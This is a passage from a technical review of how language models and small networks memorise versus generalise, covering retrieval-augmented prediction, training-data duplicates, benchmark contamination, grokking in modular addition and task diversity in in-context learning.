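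Part of that gain could come from text that Llama-2 had never been trained on. GPT-J, a smaller model, allows a cleaner comparison because it was trained on the Pile. Looking up matches in the Pile still lowered its perplexity from 6.51 to 5.85, or by about 0.15 bits per token. GPT-J had evidently not retained some details of its training data that would have helped it predict new documents. The lookup improved prediction but not text generation. In preliminary trials, it sometimes inserted a completely irrelevant token, and the neural model's text then went off topic.

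### Why long matches run out

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, compared 500 Reddit and scientific documents with the full Pile, which has 334 billion tokens. All the documents were written after the Pile was complete. Only 5% of their two-token sequences were absent from the Pile, but 98% of their ten-token sequences were, as were practically all sequences of 100 tokens. The longest match ending at a given token averaged 4.7 tokens, and the longest match in any document was 66 tokens.

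A short calculation shows why. Suppose that no token is ever more probable than q, given the text before it. A particular passage of n tokens then has a probability of at most qⁿ. A corpus of C tokens contains at most C different passages of that length, so the chance that a new passage matches any of them is at most

C × qⁿ.

The size of the corpus is fixed, while a passage's probability shrinks exponentially with its length. Merrill and colleagues assume that nine tokens in ten carry at least 1.8 bits of surprise and that the rest may be fully predictable, for an average of at least 1.62 bits per token. The Pile has about 2^38.3 tokens, so the bound for a passage of n tokens is 2^(38.3 − 1.62n). It drops below one at 24 tokens and below one in a thousand at 30. Real matches stop at much shorter lengths because most text is less predictable than this.

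Going from the Pile to 5 trillion tokens multiplies the corpus size C by 15 but lengthens the matches that the bound allows by fewer than three tokens. A lookup table that needs exact matches will therefore not cover most long contexts, however large the corpus.

Longer matches do occur, but almost always because text has been copied. When Merrill and colleagues tested 1,000-token documents from the Pile's validation set (text set aside for testing), 25% shared a passage of 50 tokens with the training data, 13.6% shared one of 100 tokens, and 2.4% appeared in the training data in full. Because of this overlap, they used later documents for their main comparison.

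Liu and colleagues also took their test documents from the Pile's validation set. Even after their filtering, the average matching context was about eight tokens long, well above the 4.7 tokens in Merrill and colleagues' newer documents. The two studies tokenised text differently and used different kinds of document, which could explain some of the gap. Some copied text probably also got past the filter, which would make 47% a little high for genuinely new writing. But it isn't clear that a filter should remove all such text because, as Liu and colleagues point out, an identical sentence in a test document could be either contamination or a quotation of the kind any new document might contain.

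### Matching by similarity

Somebody who has read "Dickens is the author of" should be able to use that memory when a new text begins "Dickens wrote", but an exact search would match only the name. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, gave a language model a memory it could search by similarity.

One method starts with a trained transformer, which converts any context into a list of 1,024 numbers before predicting the next token. The method runs the transformer over its training text and stores these numbers for every context, along with the token that came next. For a new context, it retrieves the 1,024 stored contexts with the closest numbers and makes a prediction from the tokens that followed them, giving exponentially more weight to closer contexts. It then takes a weighted average of this prediction and the transformer's own. On Wikipedia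 text, this worked best when the prediction from stored contexts had a weight of one quarter.

The transformer had trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. Letting it search the same text lowered its test perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 (0.21 bits per token) without further training. In a second experiment, a model trained on 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 19.59. Training the same architecture on about 3 billion tokens lowered perplexity to 15.17, but letting the model trained on 100 million tokens search those 3 billion lowered it to 13.73.

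This doesn't mean that lookup generally uses data better than learning does. The transformer had only 247 million parameters, or about a gigabyte, while the compressed contexts for 3 billion tokens take up over 180 gigabytes. The model trained on all the text was far too small to store it. The search also relied on a measure of similarity that the model trained on less text had learned by ordinary training.

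That learned similarity was essential. Khandelwal and colleagues trained another transformer without dropout, which discourages memorisation by randomly switching off parts of the network. The new model memorised its training set perfectly, but its validation perplexity was 28.59, compared with 17.96 for the original. When they mixed its predictions with the original model's, perplexity improved by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 from the similarity search. Both systems held the whole training set, but only the search could apply it to contexts that differed from the stored ones, which is the coupling that Feldman's theorem requires.

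The search helped most with facts, names and sentences that had near-duplicates in the training set. In one case, a test passage about the Gallipoli campaign matched a training passage almost word for word for several lines. The search gave the right next word a probability of 0.995, and the transformer alone gave it 0.025. Some of the search's success therefore comes from text copied between Wikipedia articles rather than from matching by meaning.

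An ordinary n-gram model improved the same transformer's perplexity by only 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues got much larger gains from exact matching, but they had thousands of times more text to search and no limit on the length of a match.

A designer can also build a lookup table into the network and train the two together. Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek did this in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). They started from a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small subnetworks but runs only a few for each token. They replaced some of the subnetworks with a table of learned entries, which the model looks up using the last few tokens. They kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token the same.

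The best results came from giving the table 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive on any given token. In a model with 9.9 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 1.725 to 1.711. With about 60% in the table, the model did no better than one without a table, and beyond that it did worse. In a larger version, the table improved scores on tests of reasoning even more than on tests of knowledge. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers no longer having to use computation to recognise names and set phrases. A language model apparently uses its resources best when it combines lookup with computation.

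### Repeats that survive cleaning

Nearly all developers remove duplicates before pretraining. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues checked four widely used English datasets for copied passages. C4 contains 360 million web documents, and its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. RealNews contains 31 million news articles, and its makers had discarded any that began with the same 100 characters as another. LM1B consists of single sentences from news commentary. The English part of Wiki-40B is taken from Wikipedia and had undergone little or no deduplication.

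Lee and colleagues counted two documents as near-duplicates if they shared many five-token sequences and one could be turned into the other by changing less than about a fifth of its tokens. They also searched for passages of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in more than one place.

| Dataset | Training examples that are near-duplicates | Training tokens in repeated passages | Validation examples with a near-duplicate in training |
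|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.0% | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| RealNews | 13.6% | 19.4% | 14.4% |
| LM1B | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

The most thoroughly cleaned datasets did not have the fewest repeats. News agencies sell the same article to many outlets, which change the heading or the first line, so a filter that compares opening characters misses the copies. In C4, many near-duplicates came from programs that fill in a template. Two advertisements, for example, used almost identical words, but one offered flights from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik. Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 were pairs, but one contained 250,933 documents.

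Models look better than they are when test data repeats training data. Transformer-XL, a language model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 10.1 on test sentences with a near-duplicate in the training set and 23.6 on the rest, a difference of 1.2 bits per token. Repeated sentences may also be easier to predict, since many come from templates. But when Lee and colleagues trained their own models on C4 with and without its duplicates, the models did about equally well on unique test documents, and those trained with the duplicates did better on repeated ones. Training on the copies therefore caused at least part of the advantage on repeated text.

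Deduplication also made the models copy less of their training data. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained for one epoch on the original C4, 1.9% of the tokens it generated were in passages of 50 or more tokens copied from the training data. For models trained on the deduplicated versions, the share was below 0.2%.

One 61-word sentence of promotional text about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times in C4's training set. It also occurred 61 times in the validation set, at about the same rate of roughly one document in 5,000. Memorising it therefore improves a model's predictions on C4. Whether that counts as harmful memorisation depends on whether the sentence also appears in the text that people want the model to predict.

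### Where duplicates shade into shared topics

The flight advertisements make it hard to say what a model has memorised. If we measure the counterfactual memorisation of the Halifax advertisement by removing it from the corpus and retraining the model, the prediction will hardly change, because thousands of advertisements from the same template remain. Zhang and colleagues' stock-option notices had low scores for the same reason. Yet the model has clearly memorised the template.

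If we instead removed every advertisement made from the template, the model's loss on the Halifax advertisement would go up sharply. But there is no obvious reason to stop there, because other airlines' advertisements contain similar phrases, guidebooks mention the same cities, and all sorts of commercial writing uses phrases like "book now". Each wider removal takes away more of what helped the model predict the advertisement. If we removed everything about travel, we would be testing whether the model can write about travel without having read about it, rather than whether it has memorised a text. A failure would show only that the model had learned about travel from the removed documents.

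One could try to separate memorisation from generalisation by how simple a rule can pick out the training documents a prediction depends on. If deleting the few documents that contain a certain string ruins the prediction, the model had memorised that string. If the rule has to recognise a subject or a line of argument, the model must have used something more general. The rule also has to pick out only a small number of documents, since deleting every text that contains the word "the" is simple and would ruin any model of English. Even so, this gives a scale with no natural cut-off. Removing repeats at one end of it deletes redundant copies, while removing them at the other end deletes the shared patterns that generalisation depends on.

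This matters when researchers test a model on problems that are not supposed to be in its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of test problems. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem, even if the two were worded differently. They searched a random 1% of the pretraining text and all the data from the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems.

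The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of the problems in a harder test from the programming competition site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Another language model made most of the judgements, and it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a hand-labelled sample. Such errors could matter a great deal when each problem has hundreds of candidates, so a stronger model rechecked the pairs that the first had accepted. The MBPP result is easy to believe in any case, because the problems include common exercises such as flattening a nested list. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a search tool that accepts words of similar meaning, also lists overlaps with test questions that exact matching had missed.

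Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model hadn't trained on. It stayed flat on a related set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 already scored close to chance on these, so a small improvement might have gone undetected. The model had learned something broader than the answers to particular puzzles, but probably much narrower than a general ability to reason. Researchers can't detect this difference from a benchmark score if the unseen problems are too similar to the seen ones.

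### When translations act as repeats

How much one document repeats another may also depend on the model that trains on them. A French translation of an English article is entirely new to a model that has only learned which words tend to occur together in English. A model that represents the meaning of both can learn much less from the translation than it did from the original.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, tested this by comparing the gradients of different documents, which point in similar directions when learning one document helps with the other. They took 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated collection of educational web pages, and made altered versions of each by translating it into Chinese, French and German, replacing 5% of its characters, deleting 5% of its words, and capitalising every other letter. For a range of models,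 they computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of the original and altered versions. This is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They used pairs of unrelated English documents as a baseline.

In small models, several of the alterations produced gradients no closer to the original's than those of unrelated English documents. The direction of the update depended more on the language or capitalisation than on the content. In more capable models, the altered versions' gradients were consistently closer to the original's than those of the unrelated documents. The same change occurred during training. Early on, gradients were almost useless for telling a translated pair from an unrelated one, but they became steadily more useful, and did so sooner in larger models.

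Kazdan and colleagues treat this gradient alignment as a threat because it makes part of the corpus redundant. But it also lets a model use in French what it learned in English. If the gradients of an article and its translation were at right angles, a model would have to learn every fact separately in each language. The translation adds less to a capable model because that model has already generalised to it.

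In the second experiment, Kazdan and colleagues ran about 192 million documents from the same collection through an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content. To test the effect of corpus size, they drew random samples of between 10,000 and 100 million documents and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour in the sample.

Nearest neighbours get closer as a sample grows. If the documents were spread evenly through a space of d dimensions, the gap between a document and its nearest neighbour (one minus their cosine similarity) would shrink in proportion to N^(−2/d), where N is the number of documents in the sample. The measured gap followed a power law of this kind up to about a million documents, but it shrank much faster once samples exceeded 10 million. In a corpus of 44 million documents written by language models,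 the faster shrinking began at about a tenth of the sample size, which suggests that synthetic text is less varied.

The break may be an effect of sampling rather than a scale at which web text suddenly becomes repetitive. If many documents in the full collection have exactly one close counterpart, a random sample of a million documents has only a 0.5% chance of including a given document's counterpart, while a sample of 100 million has a 52% chance. Measured repetition would then rise with sample size even though the collection stayed the same. Either way, a developer who checks a small sample for semantic repeats will badly underestimate how many the full corpus contains.

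### The effective number of documents

To work out what such repeats cost, Kazdan and colleagues derived an effective sample size. This is the number of unrelated documents that would give as reliable an average gradient as the n documents the model actually trained on:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K_eff).

Here ρ is the similarity between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning. It ranges from 0 for a model that treats them as unrelated to 1 for a model that treats them as identical. K_eff is the effective number of distinct meanings, defined as one divided by the probability that two randomly chosen documents have the same meaning. If all meanings are equally common, K_eff equals the number of meanings.

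The formula comes from averaging gradients. When n gradients are independent, the variance of their average is proportional to 1/n. But each document has the same meaning as any given one of the other n − 1 documents with probability 1/K_eff. When two documents have the same meaning, their gradients share a fraction ρ of their variation, and averaging can't cancel the shared part. This multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(n − 1)/K_eff.

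Suppose a corpus has 100 million equally common meanings and a model trains on 100 million documents drawn from them at random. If ρ is 0.5, the denominator is 1.5, and the documents are worth about 67 million unrelated ones. The same documents would be worth about 91 million to a weaker model with a ρ of 0.1, and 50 million to a model with a ρ of 1. More documents bring diminishing returns. With ρ at 0.5, a billion documents are worth only about 167 million, and no number of documents can be worth more than K_eff/ρ, which is 200 million.

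The formula is misleading when a few meanings are very common. Lee and colleagues found a group of 250,933 near-duplicates that makes up about 0.07% of C4. The chance of drawing two documents from this group is about one in two million, so K_eff can't be much above 2 million, whatever the rest of the corpus contains. With ρ at 0.5, the formula treats all 360 million documents as worth about 4 million, even though about 97% of them have no near-duplicate. A group of copies this large can distort an average gradient, but the model can still learn from the other documents.

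The formula also assumes that the model should learn a wider range of meanings than its corpus contains. If new text will repeat the same meanings at the same rates, the repeats in training accurately reflect how often those meanings will recur, much as the wedding sentence does in C4.

### Training on a limited pool

Kazdan and colleagues also trained models on documents sampled at random, with repeats allowed, from pools of between 100,000 and 100 million unique documents. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, and larger models trained on more text, following the rules of Hoffmann and colleagues. For comparison, they trained another set of models on almost entirely fresh documents.

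The smallest models did about as well with a limited pool as with fresh text. The penalty grew rapidly with scale, so a developer who ran only small trials would have predicted too low a loss for the larger models. Kazdan and colleagues described the proportional increase in loss with the formula

a × C^β × K^(−γ),

where C is the amount of computation, K is the size of the pool, and the other three numbers are fitted to the results. Its predictions of the loss were off by 0.77% on average. When they estimated K from the similarity of nearest neighbours, as one would have to for a real corpus, the average error was 0.90%.

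Kazdan and colleagues used exact repeats as a stand-in for translations and paraphrases in these runs, because their budget didn't cover models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates. They described exact repeats as a worst case. The larger models also drew more documents from each pool and therefore repeated them more often, which would raise the penalty even if model size didn't affect how a model handles repeats. They found that the ratio of computation to pool size couldn't fully explain the penalty, and took this as support for the idea that larger models are more sensitive to meaning. But an exact copy has the same gradient as the original in a model of any size, so greater sensitivity to meaning can't explain the penalty in these runs.

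Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments on MBPP also provide direct evidence that exact copies and semantic duplicates have different effects. Training on exact copies of half the problems raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on those problems and by 2 points on the other half. Training on semantic duplicates raised it by 9 and 7 points respectively. The reworded versions helped less with recalling particular answers and more with solving new problems, which fits Feldman and colleagues' proof that varied examples reduce the need to memorise.

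## Does fresh data lead a small network to the exact rule?

Arithmetic is easier to study than language, where nobody can write down the exact rules a model should learn. Researchers know the rules of arithmetic in advance and can train a network small enough to reverse-engineer.

The best-studied case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and a sum that reaches p starts again from 0. When p is 113, for example, 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113, or 17. The full table of sums has 113², or 12,769, entries, and storing all the answers takes about 87,000 bits, whereas the rule is a single operation. A small network has room for either the table or the rule, and researchers can tell from its weights which one it has learned.

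### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for p = 113, about 3,830 sums, and tested it on the rest. The transformer eventually got almost all of the unseen sums right, and the researchers worked out how it computed them.

The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents this angle by its cosine and sine. To add two numbers, it adds their angles using two identities from school trigonometry:

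cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Sums that pass 113 need no special treatment, because 113 steps around the circle lead back to the start. The network then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

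With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so the network adds up the scores from several frequencies. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five waves peak at the right answer, but their other high points fall in different places. If the waves have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

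Several measurements support this account. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies stand out in the numbers that represent the inputs, and the later parts of the network use five of those six. Of the 512 neurons, 433 respond almost entirely to a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five cosine waves accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

The strongest evidence comes from interventions. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose sharply. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 nats from guessing at random among 113 answers. Networks with other random starting weights learned different frequencies but used the same algorithm.

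*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the frequencies come from in a simpler two-layer network. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts strongest, with its input and output waves best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate the neuron. A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but the noise cancels out across many neurons whose waves start at evenly spread points.

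He and colleagues mostly trained networks on all 529 sums for p = 23, repeating the same sums throughout training. The networks learned the waves even though a lookup table would have been enough to get every sum right.

### From table to rule in one training run

Nanda and colleagues also trained their network on heavily repeated data, using all 3,830 training sums in every update for 40,000 epochs. The network soon answered all the training sums correctly but failed on the others, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalisation, called grokking, in 2022.

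The training used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the network's weights unless keeping them large helps fit the data. In Nanda and colleagues' modular addition runs, grokking occurred only with weight decay or a similar constraint. Dropout also led to grokking in some runs.

Knowing the final algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it earlier in training. They calculated the test loss using only the five key frequencies, which shows how well the rule works by itself. They also calculated the training loss with those frequencies removed, which shows how well the network can do without the rule. The two measures divide the run into three phases:

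| Phase | Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | The training loss fell, even with the key frequencies removed. The test loss stayed high. |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The ordinary training and test losses barely moved, but the network came to rely on the key frequencies for its training answers. |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The weights shrank sharply, the remains of the table disappeared and the test loss suddenly dropped. |

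The network had therefore already built the rule when it suddenly improved on unseen sums. Until then, the lookup table's wrong answers on those sums had outweighed the rule's correct ones.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* argues that the rule appears even earlier. This 2026 paper studies simpler networks without attention and finds that their weights contain much of the wave structure before they generalise. One network, trained on heavily mislabelled sums, got 0.40% of answers right, while an idealised network built from the phases of its waves got 95.8% right. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. But whoever builds the idealised network supplies clean waves and the correct way to combine them, so the result shows that the original network contained useful phases but not that it could use them.

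The length of the delay depends on how much of the table the network trains on. With 10% or 20% of the sums, Nanda and colleagues saw no generalisation within 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50%, generalisation came late, but sooner with more data. With 60% or more, the training and test losses fell together, so there was no grokking.

The number of examples doesn't explain this by itself. For p = 401, networks trained on about 16,000 sums (10% of the table) never generalised, although about 7,700 sums had been enough for immediate generalisation at p = 113. Networks trained on 20% of the larger table generalised at once. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi et al., 2024) offers a possible reason. Early in training, a network behaves like a simpler kind of learner that compares inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. The paper proves that such a learner can't generalise on modular addition unless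 it has seen at least a constant fraction of all the pairs. Networks that later stop behaving this way and keep their weights small can generalise from far fewer pairs.

### Tasks with unlimited examples

Modular addition with p = 113 has too few possible inputs to study long training without repetition. Batches of 100 new sums would use up every possible sum in 128 updates, and the networks needed thousands. Nanda and colleagues therefore used three tasks with far more possible inputs. For each task, they compared a network that received new random examples at every step with one that trained repeatedly on a small fixed set.

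In the first task, a one-layer transformer added pairs of five-digit numbers. There are 10¹⁰ such pairs, so training almost never repeated one. The training and test losses fell together, in a series of drops as the network learned different digits of the answer. Another network, trained on only 700 pairs, first fitted those pairs, and its test loss fell suddenly much later.

A good heuristic could also succeed on almost all new pairs. In random sums, a carry starts in the units column and passes through all four other columns only about once in 22,000 examples, so failing on these sums would barely raise the average loss. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the modular addition network to identify its algorithm, but for five-digit addition they report only the losses.

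The second task was to predict repeated subsequences. Each example was a random string of tokens in which one stretch appeared twice, such as 8 3 1 9 in

7 2 **8 3 1 9** 3 **8 3 1 9** 9 2 5.

In the sequence 8 3 1 9 8 3 1 9, a network that has reached the second 8 can predict the following 3, 1 and 9 by looking back. A two-layer transformer does this with two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. One head marks each position with the token that came before it. The other, called an induction head, looks for a position marked with the current token and predicts the token at that position. This works even for strings the network has never seen.

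When the network trained on fresh strings at every step, its loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped sharply as induction heads formed. Training and test losses were the same throughout. When it trained on only 512 strings, the network first memorised them and generalised later.

In the third, simpler task, each string contained exactly one token numbered 10 or above, and the network had to output it, which it could do by learning ten separate associations. Both losses again fell suddenly on fresh data, and the network again grokked when trained on 512 examples. In all three tasks, learning was abrupt with or without repetition, but the gap between training and test performance appeared only when the data were limited.

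Nanda and colleagues speculate that learning is abrupt when an algorithm has several parts that are useless alone. In a random string, knowing the previous token doesn't help predict the next one, so a head that records it lowers the loss only if something like an induction head can use it. In their account, both parts are crude at first, and the gradients that would improve them are weak. As each part improves, the other becomes more useful, and learning speeds up.

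### Progress hidden in the weights

Sparse parity is a harder test of whether fresh data are enough. Each input is a string of n random bits, and the label says whether the number of ones in k secret positions is odd or even. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of secret positions and about 10¹⁵ possible strings, so examples practically never repeat. Knowing one or two of the secret bits doesn't help predict the label, because an unknown bit can still flip it, so the network can't improve its predictions by learning a simpler pattern first.

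In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on fresh batches of such strings. Accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then jumped. The weights changed steadily during the plateau, so the network was not finding the right positions by random search. Averaged over the data, the gradient differs slightly between the secret positions and the others, and training gradually amplifies this difference until it affects the predictions.

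Fresh data led these networks to the exact rule, but the training time needed rises steeply with the number of secret positions. If a run stops during the plateau, its loss looks like complete failure, whether the network was close to learning the rule or would have needed a thousand times longer. When Barak and colleagues reused a small sample instead, the networks could fit it before learning the rule, and grokking appeared.

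### Why the rule replaces the table

Once a network answers every training example correctly, it may seem to have no reason to replace its lookup table. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the reason is the cost of the table. With weight decay, training minimises

prediction loss + α × ½‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights, called their norm, and α sets the strength of the weight decay. A correct answer can always lower the prediction loss a little further by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way. A mechanism that produces confident answers with small weights is therefore cheaper, or in Varma and colleagues' term more efficient, and training gradually strengthens it at the expense of others.

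A network needs larger weights to store a table as the training set grows, because each new example needs its own entry. A rule already gives the right answer for a new example, so the weights it needs stay the same size. The table therefore needs smaller weights than the rule only when there are very few examples. Varma and colleagues call the number of examples at which the two need equally large weights the critical dataset size.

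This explains why the network settles on the rule, but grokking also requires it to learn the table faster than the rule. Varma and colleagues built a minimal simulation of two mechanisms, one right on all inputs and the other right only on the training set. Test performance improved late when the general mechanism was more efficient but slower to learn. It improved at once when both were equally fast to learn, and never when the general mechanism was slower and less efficient. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also treats grokking as a race between the two mechanisms, with timings that depend on model size.

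Varma and colleagues measured separately how large a network's weights must be to reach a given level of confidence by memorising and by using the trigonometric rule. They trained some networks on sums with random answers, which the networks could only memorise. The more answers these networks had to store, the larger the weights they needed. For networks that relied almost entirely on the rule, the size of the training set did not affect the weights needed. But the size needed varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some memorising networks needed smaller weights than some that used the rule.

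The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on the complete table until the networks had learned modular addition, then continued training on only part of it. The rule still gave the correct answer to every remaining sum. But when too few sums remained, the networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on the removed sums fell to almost zero.

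The change was abrupt, and it happened at about the same dataset size regardless of the strength of the weight decay. The theory also predicts this, because the strength affects how fast the network moves towards the more efficient mechanism but not which mechanism is more efficient. Varma and colleagues replicated the effect on other tasks. They caused the forgetting only by removing training examples, whereas networks often forget because they are trained on new material.

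Near the critical size, the two mechanisms should be about equally strong. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums each, and at least six ended with a mixture of memorisation and the rule. One reached 83% accuracy on unseen sums. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. So the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on 20% of all possible sums, or about 2,550, might also have generalised if training had lasted much longer than 40,000 epochs.

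Slow learning could also explain an apparent conflict over weight decay. For p = 53, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised at the usual weight decay but did at five times that strength. They suggested that the small table was easy to memorise, so stronger weight decay was needed to displace the memorised solution. Under Varma and colleagues' theory, the networks should eventually generalise at the usual strength too.

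The theory doesn't fully explain grokking, because other researchers have observed it without any weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself slightly favours more efficient mechanisms, which would add to the effect of weight decay. They also point out that the switch is sharp only when there are no useful approximations between the memorised table and the exact rule. Language has many such approximations, and a model can gain from each one without ever reaching an exact rule.

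When training data never repeats, a lookup table of memorised examples is of little use, and weight decay penalises each entry the network adds. Both discourage memorisation, but neither makes the rule easier to find.

### When more examples slow learning

More data can make a rule slower to learn. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers on the Needleman–Wunsch procedure, which biologists use to align genetic sequences. Given two strings of five letters, each network had to produce a table of 36 scores, in which each inner entry depends on the letters and on three neighbouring entries. An answer counted as correct only if all 36 scores were right. The training sets ranged from 200 to 100,000 examples, out of about a million possible inputs.

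Networks trained on small datasets didn't generalise. Among the networks that did, those trained on an intermediate amount of data needed the fewest updates to reach 98% accuracy on unseen inputs. With larger datasets, the gap between training and test accuracy almost closed, but both took longer to rise. This slowdown isn't grokking, because the networks were just as slow to fit their training data. For comparison, when the task was multiplying three-digit numbers, more data sped up learning at first and then made little difference, up to half a million examples.

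So and colleagues also added four random bits to the end of each alignment table. The network could learn the table from the rule but had to memorise the bits. It learned both at about the same pace with small training sets, but with large ones it got all 36 scores right before it had memorised the four bits. Learning part of the rule evidently helped it fit the training set, and the rule was already improving predictions on unseen inputs before the network had finished memorising. The separate phases in Nanda and colleagues' network therefore don't occur in every case.

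To find out why extra data can slow learning, So and colleagues used elementary cellular automata, rows of on–off cells that Finzi and colleagues had used to test larger models. In rule 90, a cell turns on if exactly one of its two neighbours is on. This is parity with two bits, so in random rows, knowing the state of only one neighbour doesn't help predict the answer. In a small random sample, however, one neighbour may happen to match the answer slightly more often than not, which gives the network something easy to learn first. These accidental patterns weaken as the sample grows.

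Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, So and colleagues trained networks on rows in which 13 to 15 of the 20 cells were on, which makes single neighbours informative. With large training sets, these networks learned rule 90 in far fewer updates than networks trained on ordinary random rows, although the test used the same ordinary rows for both. In the second, they built a set of 2,000 rows in which single neighbours carried no information about the first step. On average, networks took longer to fit this set than a matched random set.

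They haven't measured such patterns in the alignment task, so the explanation is less certain there. They also trained their networks on a fixed, reused dataset, so they didn't test one-pass training directly. But an endless supply of uniformly random rows would contain none of these accidental patterns in the long run, which may be one reason repeating a small sample sometimes speeds up learning.

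### Can grokking happen without repetition?

Researchers disagree about whether unlimited data can produce a delay, partly because they use "delay" to mean different things. It can mean a long plateau before a network learns a rule, as happens with fresh data in sparse parity. In grokking, it means that the network does well on its training examples long before it does well on new ones. With fresh data, that gap can't appear in the usual training curve, because every new batch is also a test. Nanda and colleagues' results on fresh data agree with this.

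Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters that trained on most of its text only once. They examined ten versions of the model saved during pretraining. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each version to follow instructions and tested it on benchmarks in mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. Benchmark scores kept rising after the loss on related training texts had levelled off, and the lag was longer for texts whose loss levelled off later.

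A low, stable loss doesn't show that the model has memorised a text. Li and colleagues note that the loss on a text may settle before the model has trained on it, and that other researchers might count this as generalisation. Under the definitions used for small networks, it is generalisation, because the model is predicting text it hasn't seen. The lag they found between predicting text well and answering benchmark questions well is an interesting result about how abilities develop, but it doesn't show that the model replaced a lookup table with a rule.

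Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for an effect closer to the original grokking. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, and found the shortest phrase in each pair that captures the contrast. They used the model's exposure to these phrases during pretraining in place of the usual split between training and test data, and observed delayed generalisation for five grammatical phenomena. Short phrases repeat in pretraining even if whole documents hardly ever do, so a model can get familiar phrases right before it has learned the grammatical rule behind them.

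## Can a model memorise when no example repeats?

In a stream of new documents, the process that generates them can recur, just as short phrases can. Suppose somebody produces each training sequence by picking one of 100 biased dice at random and rolling it 200 times. The same sequence will practically never come up twice, but each die will come up about once in every 100 sequences. A model that has learned the biases of all 100 dice can recognise a die from its early rolls and predict the later ones about as well as possible, but knowing those biases won't help it predict the rolls of a 101st die.

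The one-pass argument doesn't apply to this kind of memory, because the list of dice is part of the source. In the value formula p × Δ, the chance p of recurring is 1 in 100 for a particular die but almost zero for a particular sequence.

Researchers call each of these hidden processes a task, and they call the number of different tasks behind a training set its task diversity. They can train a network on fresh sequences from a finite list of tasks to test whether it learns the list or a method that works for any task.

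### Two ways to solve a regression problem

In-context learning means using examples in the prompt to handle a task, with no change to the model's parameters. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied it with linear regression. Each task is a hidden set of eight weights, w. A prompt contains up to 16 pairs, and each pair consists of an input x, which is eight random numbers, and a target

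y = w·x + noise.

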